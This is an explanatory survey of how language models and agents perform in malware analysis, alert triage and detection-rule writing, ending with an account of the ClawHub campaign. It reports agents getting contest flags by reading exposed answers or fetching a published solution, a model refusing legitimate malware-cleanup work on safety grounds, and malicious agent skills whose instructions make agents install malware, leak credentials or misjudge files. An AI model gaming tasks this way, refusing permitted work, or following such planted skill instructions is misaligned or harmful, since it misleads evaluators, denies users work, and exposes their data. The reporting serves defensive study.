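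Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o3, did not have the large advantage they have in mathematics and coding. Deason and colleagues suspect models need more training on security data. Shortening the logs, which were often close to or above 128,000 tokens, also made little difference, perhaps because most of a log is irrelevant to any one question, or because the models answered partly from general knowledge. One of the paper's example questions is which Windows function best indicates process injection, and a model could answer that without any log.

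Answering questions about a log leaves out most of an analyst's work, because someone else has already chosen the file, run it successfully and decided what to ask. Even running the file can be difficult. Andam and colleagues got usable recordings from fewer than a third of their programs. CyberSOCEval also used only malicious samples, so its scores don't measure false alarms.

### Verdicts from identical evidence

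Choi's MARS experiment, from October 2026, used 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, almost exactly half of them malicious and the rest harmless. Choi extracted static evidence, including headers, text strings, digital signatures and YARA matches, and gave the same evidence to six models. The main test didn't include decompiled code. Each model judged every file both directly and through a list of claims, which a fixed formula turned into a label. The possible labels were benign, suspicious, malicious and unknown.

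Each claim has a category and a severity from 1 to 5. The formula multiplies the category's weight by a number that depends on the severity, then adds up the results:

score = Σ (category weight × severity multiplier)

Suppose GLM-5.2, one of the six models, makes three claims about a file. It rates suspicious system calls at severity 5 (2.2 × 1.5 = 3.3), a possible persistence mechanism at severity 3 (2.0 × 1.0 = 2.0) and a trusted signature at severity 3 (−1.5 × 1.0 = −1.5). The total is 3.8. Choi chose a threshold for each model using a separate set of files. For GLM-5.2, a file is classed as suspicious if it scores at least 3.025 and as malicious if it scores at least twice that, so this file would be classed as suspicious.

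The table combines Choi's Windows and Linux results. It counts both suspicious and malicious labels as flags, and failed requests as errors.

| Model | Accuracy: direct / claims | Recall: direct / claims | False positive rate: direct / claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.2% / 88.0% | 93.1% / 87.6% | 0.2% / 11.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.8% / 84.4% | 92.1% / 77.4% | 0.5% / 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.1% / 72.0% | 97.2% / 51.2% | 10.9% / 7.2% |
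| Gemma4-31B | 90.0% / 84.3% | 81.3% / 82.8% | 1.2% / 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.9% / 85.2% | 79.1% / 80.3% | 1.2% / 9.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.9% / 70.7% | 77.4% / 64.5% | 5.4% / 22.8% |

The advantage of direct verdicts held for all six models. Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught slightly more malware with the claims method but flagged at least eight times as many harmless files.

The direct results look far better than Project Ire's recall of 26% on hard files, but Choi's files were much easier to sort. Choi showed this by training a simple classifier on five properties: processor type, file size, the randomness of the bytes, and whether the file was packed or signed. The classifier used no code or text. On Windows programs, its balanced accuracy (the average of its recall and the share of harmless files it cleared) was 93.6%, compared with an average of 92.4% for the models' direct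 verdicts. On Linux programs, it scored 88.8% and the models 90.9%. Processor type alone was very informative, because 88% of the 32-bit Windows programs were malicious but only 14% of the 64-bit ones were.

A system could therefore do well on this collection without understanding what any program does. The models did seem to use more than these five properties. On the 300 files that the classifier was least sure about, it was right 71% of the time, while the models' direct verdicts were right 84% to 94% of the time. But some of that advantage could come from recognising product names and publishers in the text, which wouldn't help with unfamiliar software.

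Choi also had three of the models judge 59 files ten times each. With the direct method, each model flagged between 5% and 15% of the files in some runs but not in others. With the claims method, this share was 20% to 25%. The claims method uses a fixed formula, but the models listed different claims each time, so the scores changed too. A team that runs such a system only once per file would not see this variation.

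The advantage of the claims method is that anyone can see how a file got its score. Choi recalculated all 9,456 stored verdicts exactly, including 2,366 from two models that their provider had since withdrawn. A team can also change the weights and rescore old files without calling the model again. But the labels depend heavily on the formula. Two versions of it, applied to the same claims, gave the same label only 49.5% of the time. A better formula might narrow the gap with direct verdicts, although choosing the best threshold for each model did not close it. One of the withdrawn models did 16.3 points better with claims because its direct verdicts flagged so many harmless files.

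Nobody checked whether the models' claims were true or helped analysts. Choi did not compare the models with antivirus products. The harmless files included few administrative tools, which can look like malware. Choi added recordings of running programs for only 20 files, with mixed results.

### A second decompiler

Efe and Raina (2026), in *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*, gave models decompiled code and tested whether output from two decompilers was better than output from one. They compiled 50 harmless and 50 malicious C programs and decompiled each with Ghidra and RetDec, another free tool. Their measure was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high. They focused on five cheaper models and added Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison:

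| Model | Ghidra only | RetDec only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0% | 81.0% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 75.0% | 73.4% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.8% | 61.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3 35B | 79.5% | 66.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 90.3% | 85.4% |

Four of the five cheaper models did best when given both decompilers' outputs, mainly because they missed less malware. This supports SentinelOne's decision to combine tools that make different mistakes. However, Efe and Raina also told the models to classify a program as malicious if either output contained convincing evidence, which alone could have made them flag more files. Giving a model the same output twice with that instruction would show how much the second decompiler helped.

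A short checklist of suspicious behaviours, such as keylogging, helped Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judge malware about as much as a second decompiler did. When Efe and Raina gave the model the checklist, its F1 rose from 75.0% to 88.9% with Ghidra's output and from 73.4% to 90.1% with RetDec's. When the model had both outputs, however, the checklist reduced F1 from 88.9% to 85.1%. The gains with one decompiler fit the idea that written guidance helps with malware verdicts, although the model was not working as an agent. Efe and Raina treat these gains as an upper limit because the checklist describes the kinds of malware in their collection.

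The programs were small and unpacked, and the researchers compiled them as separate pieces of code instead of complete applications. More than half of the malicious ones belonged to two famous families, Mirai and MyDoom. Their source code is in a public repository, so the models may have recognised some of it from training.

### Naming what the code does

Many malware reports describe a program's behaviour in terms of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of more than 200 techniques that attackers use. In *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent*, Xuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a function that disables the monitoring done by security software. The model correctly identified this as impairing defences but added four techniques that the function didn't use. One was "indicator removal", or destroying evidence of an attack, apparently because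 the model confused removing monitoring with removing evidence. *MEVINCE* (She, 2026) warns that models reading written malware reports may similarly assign a technique because it seems plausible, without enough evidence.

Xuan and colleagues built an agent to prevent such errors. It gives the functions descriptive names and uses a quick search to find those that might implement a particular technique. For each candidate, the agent reads the function's callers and the functions it calls, as far as needed. It then applies a written guideline for that technique, which lists the required evidence and explains how to distinguish the technique from similar ones.

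To get a reliable answer key for the test, the researchers collected the leaked source code of 18 malware projects and labelled functions by hand. They compiled the programs and removed the original names. The agent had to decide whether each of 181 functions used each of 14 techniques. Its precision was 93.25%, about 10 points higher than the baseline prompts, and its recall was 93.81%, about 19 points higher.

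The researchers also tested the agent on eight real malware samples, where its precision was 87.37%. Only two of the samples had detailed expert reports, which together named seven relevant techniques. The agent found six of the seven, a recall of 85.7%, but this figure is based on very little data. It also found an average of 10.5 techniques per sample that the reports didn't mention, which the researchers confirmed by hand. Treating the reports as complete would have meant counting these findings as mistakes.

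### Where agents get stuck

Most tests of reverse engineering count only how often an agent reaches the right answer. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, September 2026) also recorded how far each agent got. Nine Claude and GPT models attempted 88 reverse engineering challenges from hacking contests. Of these, 27 came from picoCTF, a contest for students, and 61 from the harder NYU-CTF collection. With the standard prompt, the models solved between 44.7% and 62.4% of the challenges, and Claude Opus 4.7 did best.

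The researchers divided the work into eight stages. Software rules scored the stages that leave a visible trace, such as running a tool or submitting the correct flag. A language model scored the stages that require understanding. It had no information about whether the agent had succeeded, and it had to quote evidence from the agent's record before giving credit. One researcher with eight years of reverse engineering experience scored 15 runs separately and agreed with the model on 53 of 60 decisions. In six of the seven disagreements, the model was stricter.

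The table shows how many NYU-CTF runs reached each stage:

| Stage | Scored by | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Identify the file's type and protections | Rules | 100% | 99% |
| Map its structure with a disassembler or decompiler | Mostly rules | 64% | 82% |
| Understand the relevant control flow | Model | 54% | 54% |
| Recognise the main algorithm | Model | 76% | 46% |
| Name the algorithm | Model | 44% | 21% |
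| Work out what a valid input must satisfy | Model | 49% | 19% |
| Build a program that finds the answer | Rules | 81% | 54% |
| Produce the correct flag | Rules | 100% | 0% |

Successful and failed runs looked similar until the agent had to recognise the main algorithm. Failed agents usually recovered the program's general structure but not the details they needed to solve it. They tended to repeat commands and reread the whole program, while successful agents moved on to writing a script. But the table doesn't prove that poor understanding caused the failures. About half of the successful runs got no credit for working out the conditions a valid input must meet, so either the agents solved the program another way or the scoring model was too strict.

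Half of all failed runs ended when the agent had spent its budget. Benkraouda and colleagues tested whether more money would help by raising the limit from $3 to $5 per challenge. Claude Opus 4.7 then solved 14% of the challenges it had failed, and GPT-5 solved 10%. Telling another model not to give up turned 10% to 15% of its failures into successes. Most of the other runs used up the larger budget or hit a different limit, so the researchers concluded that the agents lacked competence more than resources.

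Even these small gains may overstate the benefit of the larger budget, because each agent had only one attempt per challenge in the original test, and some might have succeeded on a second attempt with the same budget. But $5 isn't much more than $3, so the result doesn't rule out that a far larger budget would help.

### Remembered answers and exposed answers

Contest solutions are often online, so a model may have seen them in training. This matters because malware analysts need help with files that nobody has written about. Benkraouda and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving models only the challenge descriptions and asking for the flags. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for two of the 27 picoCTF challenges (7.4%), and no model gave an exact flag for any NYU-CTF challenge.

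The researchers then renamed or reworded challenges that three models had already solved and ran them again. The programs didn't change, so an agent that had analysed them properly should still have succeeded. On NYU-CTF, Opus 4.7 failed 7.7% of these challenges after either change. GPT-5 failed 30% after renaming and 25% after rewording. Some of these failures probably had nothing to do with memorisation, because the test included only challenges that the model had solved once. Its success rate could only fall, and it might have failed a few even if nothing had changed.

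An agent can also find an answer without remembering it or doing the intended work. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 contest challenges, which covered several kinds of hacking besides reverse engineering. The agents obtained 1,056 flags. Language models reconstructed how each flag first appeared, and human experts checked the cases in which it came from the agent's own reasoning:

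| How the agent got the flag | Share of flags |
|---|---:|
| It carried out an attack that worked | 72.9% |
| It worked out the flag by reasoning, which experts confirmed | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

In 151 cases in the last group, the flag was exposed somewhere the agent could read it, while only 17 involved recalling or looking up a solution. In one of these 17, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the target, so it went to the contest organisers' public code repository and found a published solution containing the flag. In another, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the necessary file but described the challenge as "well-known" and gave the correct flag.

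The share of flags with neither kind of support ranged from 8.6% in one collection of challenges to 31.0% in another, so two agents with the same score could differ considerably in ability. The problem is hard to detect without reading the whole record, because a command that extracts a program's text can be a sensible step in an analysis or can print the answer directly.

Malware verdicts have a similar weakness, since a model can rely on clues such as file names or other scanners' results. Using these clues is legitimate in real work, but a score that depends on them doesn't show how well the model would judge a file without them.

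### Newer models on unpublished programs

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) avoided the memorisation problem by using only programs that the researchers wrote from scratch and kept private. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours on 19 programs, which average about 17,000 lines of code. The researchers compiled these into 262 versions, many protected by encryption and defences against debugging. Each version comes with six tasks that software can score. The authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models they tested.

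A side experiment with compression programs shows why it matters both whether a program is private and how large it is. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved every version of a small private program. They also solved every version of a well-known public program with about 200 lines changed, for around $2 to $3 each. On a large private program, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of eight versions and GPT-5.5 solved only three, for $24 to $31 each. Familiarity can evidently make a large program almost as easy as a small one.

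Four of the 19 programs imitate malware but can't do real damage. They create the traces of six kinds of malicious behaviour, including ransomware and persistence, inside a sandbox. The agent has to write a tool that removes those traces and stops the behaviour without damaging harmless files. The table shows the five strongest of the eight models that the researchers tested with their public safeguards in place:

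| Model | Versions with a usable result (of 262) | Usable results with all six tasks solved | Average malware score (of 6) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 82.3% | 5.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 31.5% | 2.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 26.9% | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 12.5% | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 3.8% | 0.31 |

GPT-6 Astra performed far better than the other models, but it often refused the work on safety grounds. It completed all six tasks for 149 of the 262 versions (57%). Protection also affected it much less than it did the other models. On comparable versions, adding protection lowered its average score by only 0.10, while Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 5.33 to 0.32.

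OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were also tested without safeguards or spending limits. In these runs, GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks on the malware programs in about 88% of attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 in about 84%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 20% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 8%. Part of the difficulty was understanding the assignment, since Opus 5.5's success rate across the whole test rose from 76.3% to 82.1% when the researchers added one sentence about how they would grade the cleanup.

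Increasing reasoning effort helped much more here than in Reveree. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 5.8% at medium effort to 55.8% at maximum effort, whereas Opus 4.7 did worse in Reveree as its effort increased. The models and programs differ, but Reveree's spending limit may also explain some of the gap, because an agent that reasoned longer at each step could run out of money after fewer steps. The conclusion that agents are limited more by competence than by resources may therefore apply only to the models and small budgets that Benkraouda and colleagues tested.

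GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the versions at least once in four attempts, but that figure depends on a private grader to identify the successful attempt. For 69 of the 262 versions, some attempts succeeded and others failed. In real work, an analyst would have to tell them apart without the grader. Running a cleanup tool on an infected virtual machine would reveal some failures, but only for changes the analyst already knows the malware made.

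### How the tests relate to malware work

These tests cover different parts of an analyst's job, and the most capable models have taken only some of them:

| Test | Malware work it resembles | Most recent models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about sandbox logs (Deason and colleagues) | Interpreting a recording that someone else has made | Models from before GPT-5 and Claude 4 |
| Verdicts from static evidence (Choi) | Sorting incoming files without reading their code | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and others |
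| Verdicts from decompiled code (Efe and Raina) | Judging small, unprotected programs | Mostly cheaper models, such as GPT-5.4 mini |
| Attack techniques (Xuan and colleagues) | Describing malware's behaviour in a report | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Contest challenges (Benkraouda and colleagues; Milner and colleagues) | Working out hidden logic and writing a script to undo it | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
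| Unpublished programs (Spence and colleagues) | Analysing large, protected programs and cleaning up after them | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 |

The contest and unpublished-program tests are most relevant to unpacking scripts and other work with a clear right answer. They are much less relevant to verdicts, because the agent never has to decide whether a program is malicious. Choi's test is the closest to that decision, but its harmless files were fairly easy to recognise and it did not include models like GPT-6 Astra.

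Models that can reverse-engineer a protected program of 17,000 lines will probably give better verdicts than the ones Choi tested. The size of the improvement is hard to predict because a model can correctly identify what a program does and still misjudge whether it is malicious, as Code Insight did with Hopper's server. Measuring the improvement would require testing the newest models on a large set of unfamiliar files, including harmless programs that behave like malware.

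## Investigating alerts and writing detection rules

Analysts often first encounter malware through an alert. Security software raises one when activity on a computer or network matches a detection rule, for example when a program contacts an address that malware has used before. A security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, then has to work out whether there is an attack. Usually there isn't. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite a measurement at one large SOC where only about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack.

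### From alert to decision

SOCs typically divide their analysts into tiers. Tier 1 analysts either close an alert or escalate it to tier 2 for a full investigation. Tier 3 analysts hunt for threats that the software missed.

Tier 1 work starts with enrichment, or gathering context about the alert. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps at a university's SOC. If a campus computer has contacted a suspicious address, the analyst looks up the address's reputation, searches the logs for the internal address that contacted it, and then finds out which device was using that internal address and who owns the device. Each lookup involves a different system, so analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small part of it deciding whether alerts are real.

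SOCs have automated some of this work for years with playbooks, which are fixed sequences of steps. A playbook might look up the IP address behind a suspicious login and disable the account if the address is on a blocklist. It follows the same rules every time, so it is easy to test, but it can't follow a clue that its author didn't anticipate. Other systems filter alerts statistically. *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes one that groups similar command lines and, by its developers' figures, removes 82% of false alerts while misclassifying at most 0.1% of malicious ones.

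Unlike a playbook, which follows predefined steps, an agent chooses its own steps and decides when it has searched enough. This lets it follow unexpected clues. For example, if a suspicious address belongs to a large cloud provider, the agent might look for the program that made the connection.

### Analysts with an assistant

Analysts in security operations centers (SOCs) first used language models mainly to explain things. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The model had no access to the company's systems. About 31% of the queries concerned commands, often asking what one did, and 22% asked for help with writing. The analysts rarely left decisions to the model. According to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, they preferred evidence and context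 that helped them make their own decisions.

Banstola and colleagues built an agent that does the lookups itself and drafts a report but can't close tickets or change anything in the SOC's systems. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in the university's SOC during a 14-month study funded by the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. Six experienced analysts used the agent on 108 tickets of their choice between April and July 2026.

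The analysts reused at least some of the agent's text on 98 tickets (91%), but they kept its verdict on only 72 (67%). The published counts imply this breakdown:

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst changed it to |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | – |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | Benign (26), malicious (2) |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | Benign (7), uncertain (1) |

Analysts made many of the changes based on local knowledge. Fifteen of the uncertain tickets involved a tunnelling service that looks suspicious in isolation but is normal at a university where students run their own devices. The analysts never overturned any of the agent's 38 benign verdicts. The agent may have been right every time, or the analysts may have checked those verdicts less carefully. It is unclear which, because nobody re-examined the tickets independently.

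The analysts hardly used the agent until it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had looked up. It handled three tickets in the first four weeks and 105 afterwards. A model can invent a sentence about an address's reputation, but ordinary software outside the model's control produced these screenshots. The rest of the report could still be wrong. In one draft, the agent invented a suspicious web domain, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it had come from.

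Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three most frequent users saved 30% to 50% of their time. This evidence is weak because the comparison relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long tickets take by hand. One analyst estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, but had a median time of 20.6 minutes with the agent.

### Two randomised trials

Randomised trials allow fairer comparisons, but companies with a stake in the results were involved in both main trials. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two simulated alerts with or without an agent from Dropzone AI. Those with the agent finished 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other. Dropzone belongs to the association and supported the project, although the association says the company did not influence the content.

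The accuracy results are less clear. The association reports gains of 22% and 29%, but Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives scores of 97% versus 86% for one alert and 85% versus 81% for the other, which would be gains of about 13% and 5%. Participants also had to confirm a malicious finding for both alerts, so the trial provides little evidence about harmless alerts, which make up most of a SOC's work.

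In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), Microsoft tested its own agent for sorting emails that employees report as phishing. In the study, 167 outside analysts each judged 25 emails. One group worked without the agent. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious listed first. A third group got the emails in the same order as the second but didn't know about the agent.

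In Microsoft's main result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, as was the case on the 93 emails in the collection, and that analysts skip every email it classifies as harmless, as they do in the product, which closes those emails itself. If the agent's precision and recall were both 80%, close to Microsoft's internal measurements, and a fifth of the emails were malicious, the figure would fall to 3.1. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from skipping emails and the rest from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

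Because the agent had made no mistakes, Bono inserted some wrong verdicts. When the agent labeled a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the label missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. Labeling harmless emails malicious had no statistically significant effect. Bono concludes that there is little point in having analysts review emails the agent labels harmless, because they will probably agree with it.

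But analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54% of those emails, and nobody catches any if the agent closes them without review. If employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, to an agent with 80% precision and recall, the agent would close 880, including 24 malicious ones. Analysts who reviewed all 880 would catch about 13 of the 24 if they saw the agent's verdicts and about 20 if they didn't. Either review would take 12 to 14 hours at the trial's average speeds. Some organisations would reasonably decide that this isn't worth the time, but those that do review closed emails should hide the agent's verdict from the reviewer.

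### How often agents close real attacks

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents working without analysts. The researchers, from two US universities and Google, replayed four days of recorded activity that included a simulated attack. Agents had to close or escalate 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. All five common agent designs did badly with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest design, limited to three searches, wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The others used more computation and wrongly closed up to 70.2%.

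The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong, though it may only mean that they searched for the wrong thing. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. Having an agent review its own work reduced accuracy. In one design, the review corrected 25 decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong, which may help explain why G DATA's repeated verification passes failed.

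Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The system may close an alert only if it has positive evidence of a harmless cause or has searched thoroughly. It wrongly closed only 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. In a smaller test, the evidence-gathering agent alone caught as many attacks as the full system, so most of the improvement probably came from how it gathered evidence. The other agents mainly reduced false alarms.

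The 3.1% figure probably overstates how well the system would perform elsewhere. Two web-server rules had raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Simply escalating every alert from those rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, although an agent given one alert at a time couldn't have detected this pattern. The system also caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second simulated scenario, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

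Amazon Web Services reported a similar miss rate for its agent but many more false alarms. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested the agent on 794 simulated cloud incidents. The agent missed 14 of 475 attacks (2.9%) and wrongly escalated 85 of 319 harmless cases (26.6%). The company estimates that its human analysts detect 85% to 90% of attacks and correctly dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms, but those estimates come from daily operations, not from these incidents.

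These tests involved many alerts from real attacks, so the same error rates would have very different consequences in an ordinary SOC. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and one comes from a real attack:

| Agent | Wrongly closes a real alert | Harmless alerts escalated per day |
|---|---|---:|
| Simplest design (Tsegai and colleagues) | Every two or three days | About 10 |
| Three-agent system (Tsegai and colleagues) | About once a month | About 120 |
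| Amazon's agent (Begimher and colleagues) | About once a month | About 2,700 |

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, analysts would need about 20 hours a day for the three-agent system's false alarms and about 440 hours a day for those from Amazon's agent.

### When an agent should close an alert alone

An analyst who receives a wrongly escalated alert loses some time but can correct the mistake. If an agent wrongly closes an alert, the attacker may keep access to the system, and the SOC may never learn of the error. Researchers account for this difference in their scoring. Begimher and colleagues weight detecting attacks nine times as heavily as dismissing false alarms, and analysts in Bono's study earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. They chose these ratios without measuring the actual consequences of the errors, which depend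 on what the attacker can reach.

A wrongly closed alert doesn't always mean a missed attack, because an attack can trigger many alerts. All 225 attack alerts in the main test by Tsegai and colleagues came from one simulated campaign, and even the worst agent escalated some of them. A quieter attack might trigger only one or two alerts, so counting missed attacks is more informative than counting closed alerts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) counted missed attacks in a simulated company and found that language models removed about 90% of the false alarms they received, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks.

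Canale got better results by limiting what the model could decide. A fixed policy sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, so about 80% of detected attacks reached them whatever the model concluded. The model could close other alerts only if it reported at least 90% confidence. Gemini 4 closed none of the other 25 detected attacks in three simulations, but it closed four in three further simulations.

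Letting an agent close alerts is easiest to justify when analysts would never have read them. Ndichu and colleagues describe growing backlogs and analysts who cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts. An agent that examines these otherwise unread alerts and escalates a few can only improve detection, as long as analysts have time for the ones it escalates. An agent that replaces careful human review needs a much lower miss rate. In either case, a SOC should require positive evidence that an alert is harmless before the agent closes it, and should send alerts about its most important systems to a person.

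Security teams can test whether the agent is good enough by regularly staging harmless imitations of attacks and counting how many it closes. Checking a random sample of closed alerts won't reveal this. In the example with 10,000 alerts a day, the three-agent system would wrongly close only about one in 320,000, so a reviewer who checked 1,000 closed alerts would almost certainly find no mistakes.

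### Eight rules and one piece of malware

The number of alerts depends on the detection rules, and agents have started writing those too. In *Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2* (August 2026), Chris Botelho, an engineer at the security company LimaCharlie, described having Anthropic's Claude write and test rules for a malware sample. The sample, which he downloaded from a public malware collection, was a self-extracting archive that silently installs four files and launches three of them.

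Claude examined the file without running it and wrote eight detection rules. It then set up a Windows machine in Microsoft's cloud, installed LimaCharlie's monitoring software and ran the malware. Four of the rules didn't fire. Claude investigated and revised the rules, and all eight fired in a second test. The cloud machine cost about $0.36, not counting Botelho's subscription to Claude.

The first run is the most useful part of the demonstration because, without it, a SOC might have installed all eight rules and believed it had protection that didn't exist.

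The second run is much weaker evidence, because Claude had revised the rules to fit the same sample. A rule that matches only the sample's hash would pass but miss a copy with one changed byte. A rule that fires whenever any program starts would also pass, but it would send the SOC constant false alarms.

To find out how well the rules recognise variants, Botelho would have to run related samples that Claude hadn't seen. He would also have to apply the rules to ordinary activity on many computers to measure false alarms, because even a rare mistake can produce many of them. Canale's simulated company has 200 employees and records about 415,000 events a day, so a rule that wrongly matched one event in 10,000 would raise about 40 false alarms daily. But when Canale tuned rules to ignore activity that had caused false alarms, the system lost two-thirds of its recall on new types of attack.

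This is also a vendor's account of its own product, based on one sample. Botelho published the sample's hash and the prompts, so others can repeat the exercise, but they will probably get different rules. He ran the same prompts on the file several times and got different output each time. A SOC would therefore need to test each set of rules it plans to install, even if an earlier set from the same agent had worked well.

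## Poisoned skill libraries: the ClawHub campaign

A security team can test detection rules before installing them, as Botelho did, but many people install agent skills without even reading them. In early 2026, attackers took advantage of this by publishing more than a thousand malicious skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace.

### Why installing a skill resembles installing software

A skill's text steers the agent, and its scripts run with the agent's permissions. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that a user approves a skill once, and that approval covers everything the skill does later. A skill's access depends on the agent. The same skill runs in isolation on Anthropic's servers but can run with all of the user's permissions in Claude Code, although Claude Code now offers isolation too. In December 2025, security researchers demonstrated the danger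 with a GIF-making skill that also downloaded ransomware and encrypted the user's files.

A skill can do harm even if it contains no script, because the agent may follow instructions in the skill's text to run commands or send files somewhere. An agent loads a skill in order to follow it, whereas text planted in a malware sample at least reaches the agent as material to analyze.

According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, a malicious skill can act through the accounts the agent is already logged in to. A security team's agent may have access to malware samples that contain victims' data, passwords for security products and internal logs. An intruder who read those logs would learn what the team had noticed. A skill could also corrupt the agent's judgement, for example with an instruction to treat one malware family as harmless. That would affect every file the agent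 examined, without any data having to leave the network.

### The campaign

ClawHub is a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent that became popular in early 2026. *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), a report by the security company Koi, describes how Koi researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. They found 341 malicious skills, and Yomtov validated every finding. Koi attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc and disclosed on 1 February. Koi wrote the report in the agent's voice and credits the agent with first raising the concern, but readers need not take this literally.

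*ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, traces the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven attackers uploaded 386. By 5 February, Antiy had found at least 1,184 in ClawHub's history and traced them to twelve accounts. Two of these accounts had uploaded 677 and 390 skills, together 90% of the total. The number of people behind the accounts is unknown. Antiy's total includes a few skills that Koi considers separate from the main campaign.

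Most of the skills were advertised as tools for popular tasks such as trading cryptocurrency or summarising YouTube videos. Their documentation included instructions to install another program first, and that program was the malware. It stole saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, chat logs and the keys that developers use to log in to servers. Of the few skills that worked differently, one was presented as a weather assistant and stole the user's keys for paid AI services, while others gave the attacker remote control of the computer.

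The number of victims is unclear. Sixty of the skills were still available when Antiy published its report, and their download counts totaled 14,285. But attackers can inflate download counts, and a download infected a computer only if the user or the agent also followed the instructions.

An attacker needed only a GitHub account at least a week old to publish on ClawHub. Antiy quotes Koi's assessment that there was virtually no security review. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that ClawHub could not have told the twelve accounts apart from those of honest newcomers in advance, because nothing tied an account to a verified identity.

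### What the marketplace changed

OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, first added a way for users to report skills. ClawHub automatically hid any skill reported by at least three different users. Antiy called this necessary but far from sufficient. Reports also help only after someone notices a problem, which may be after the theft.

On 7 February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill using Code Insight and its database of known malware. ClawHub would automatically approve skills judged benign, attach a warning to suspicious ones and block malicious ones. It would also rescan every active skill daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that this was "not a silver bullet", because harmful instructions in plain language don't match a virus signature.

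By late November, the marketplace had added more checks. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes a system that combines outside scanners with ClawHub's own, ClawScan. ClawScan checks whether the access a skill requests fits its stated purpose, so a skill that needs a password isn't automatically suspect. Each skill receives a status, such as "Pass", "Review" or "Malicious", and a separate rating of how much power it has. OpenClaw also bans misleading installation requirements and bulk publishing of low-effort skills. Both bans would have covered the campaign. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says ClawHub can ban publishers automatically after a warning, but anyone can still publish.

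These changes cover only one marketplace. Li, Wu and colleagues describe a malicious skill on another, skills.sh, that was installed more than 1.7 million times in July 2026. The hosting platforms removed it within 12 hours of learning about it, but copies remained in other collections and on users' computers. The skill format has no way to recall these copies.

### Why the counts differ

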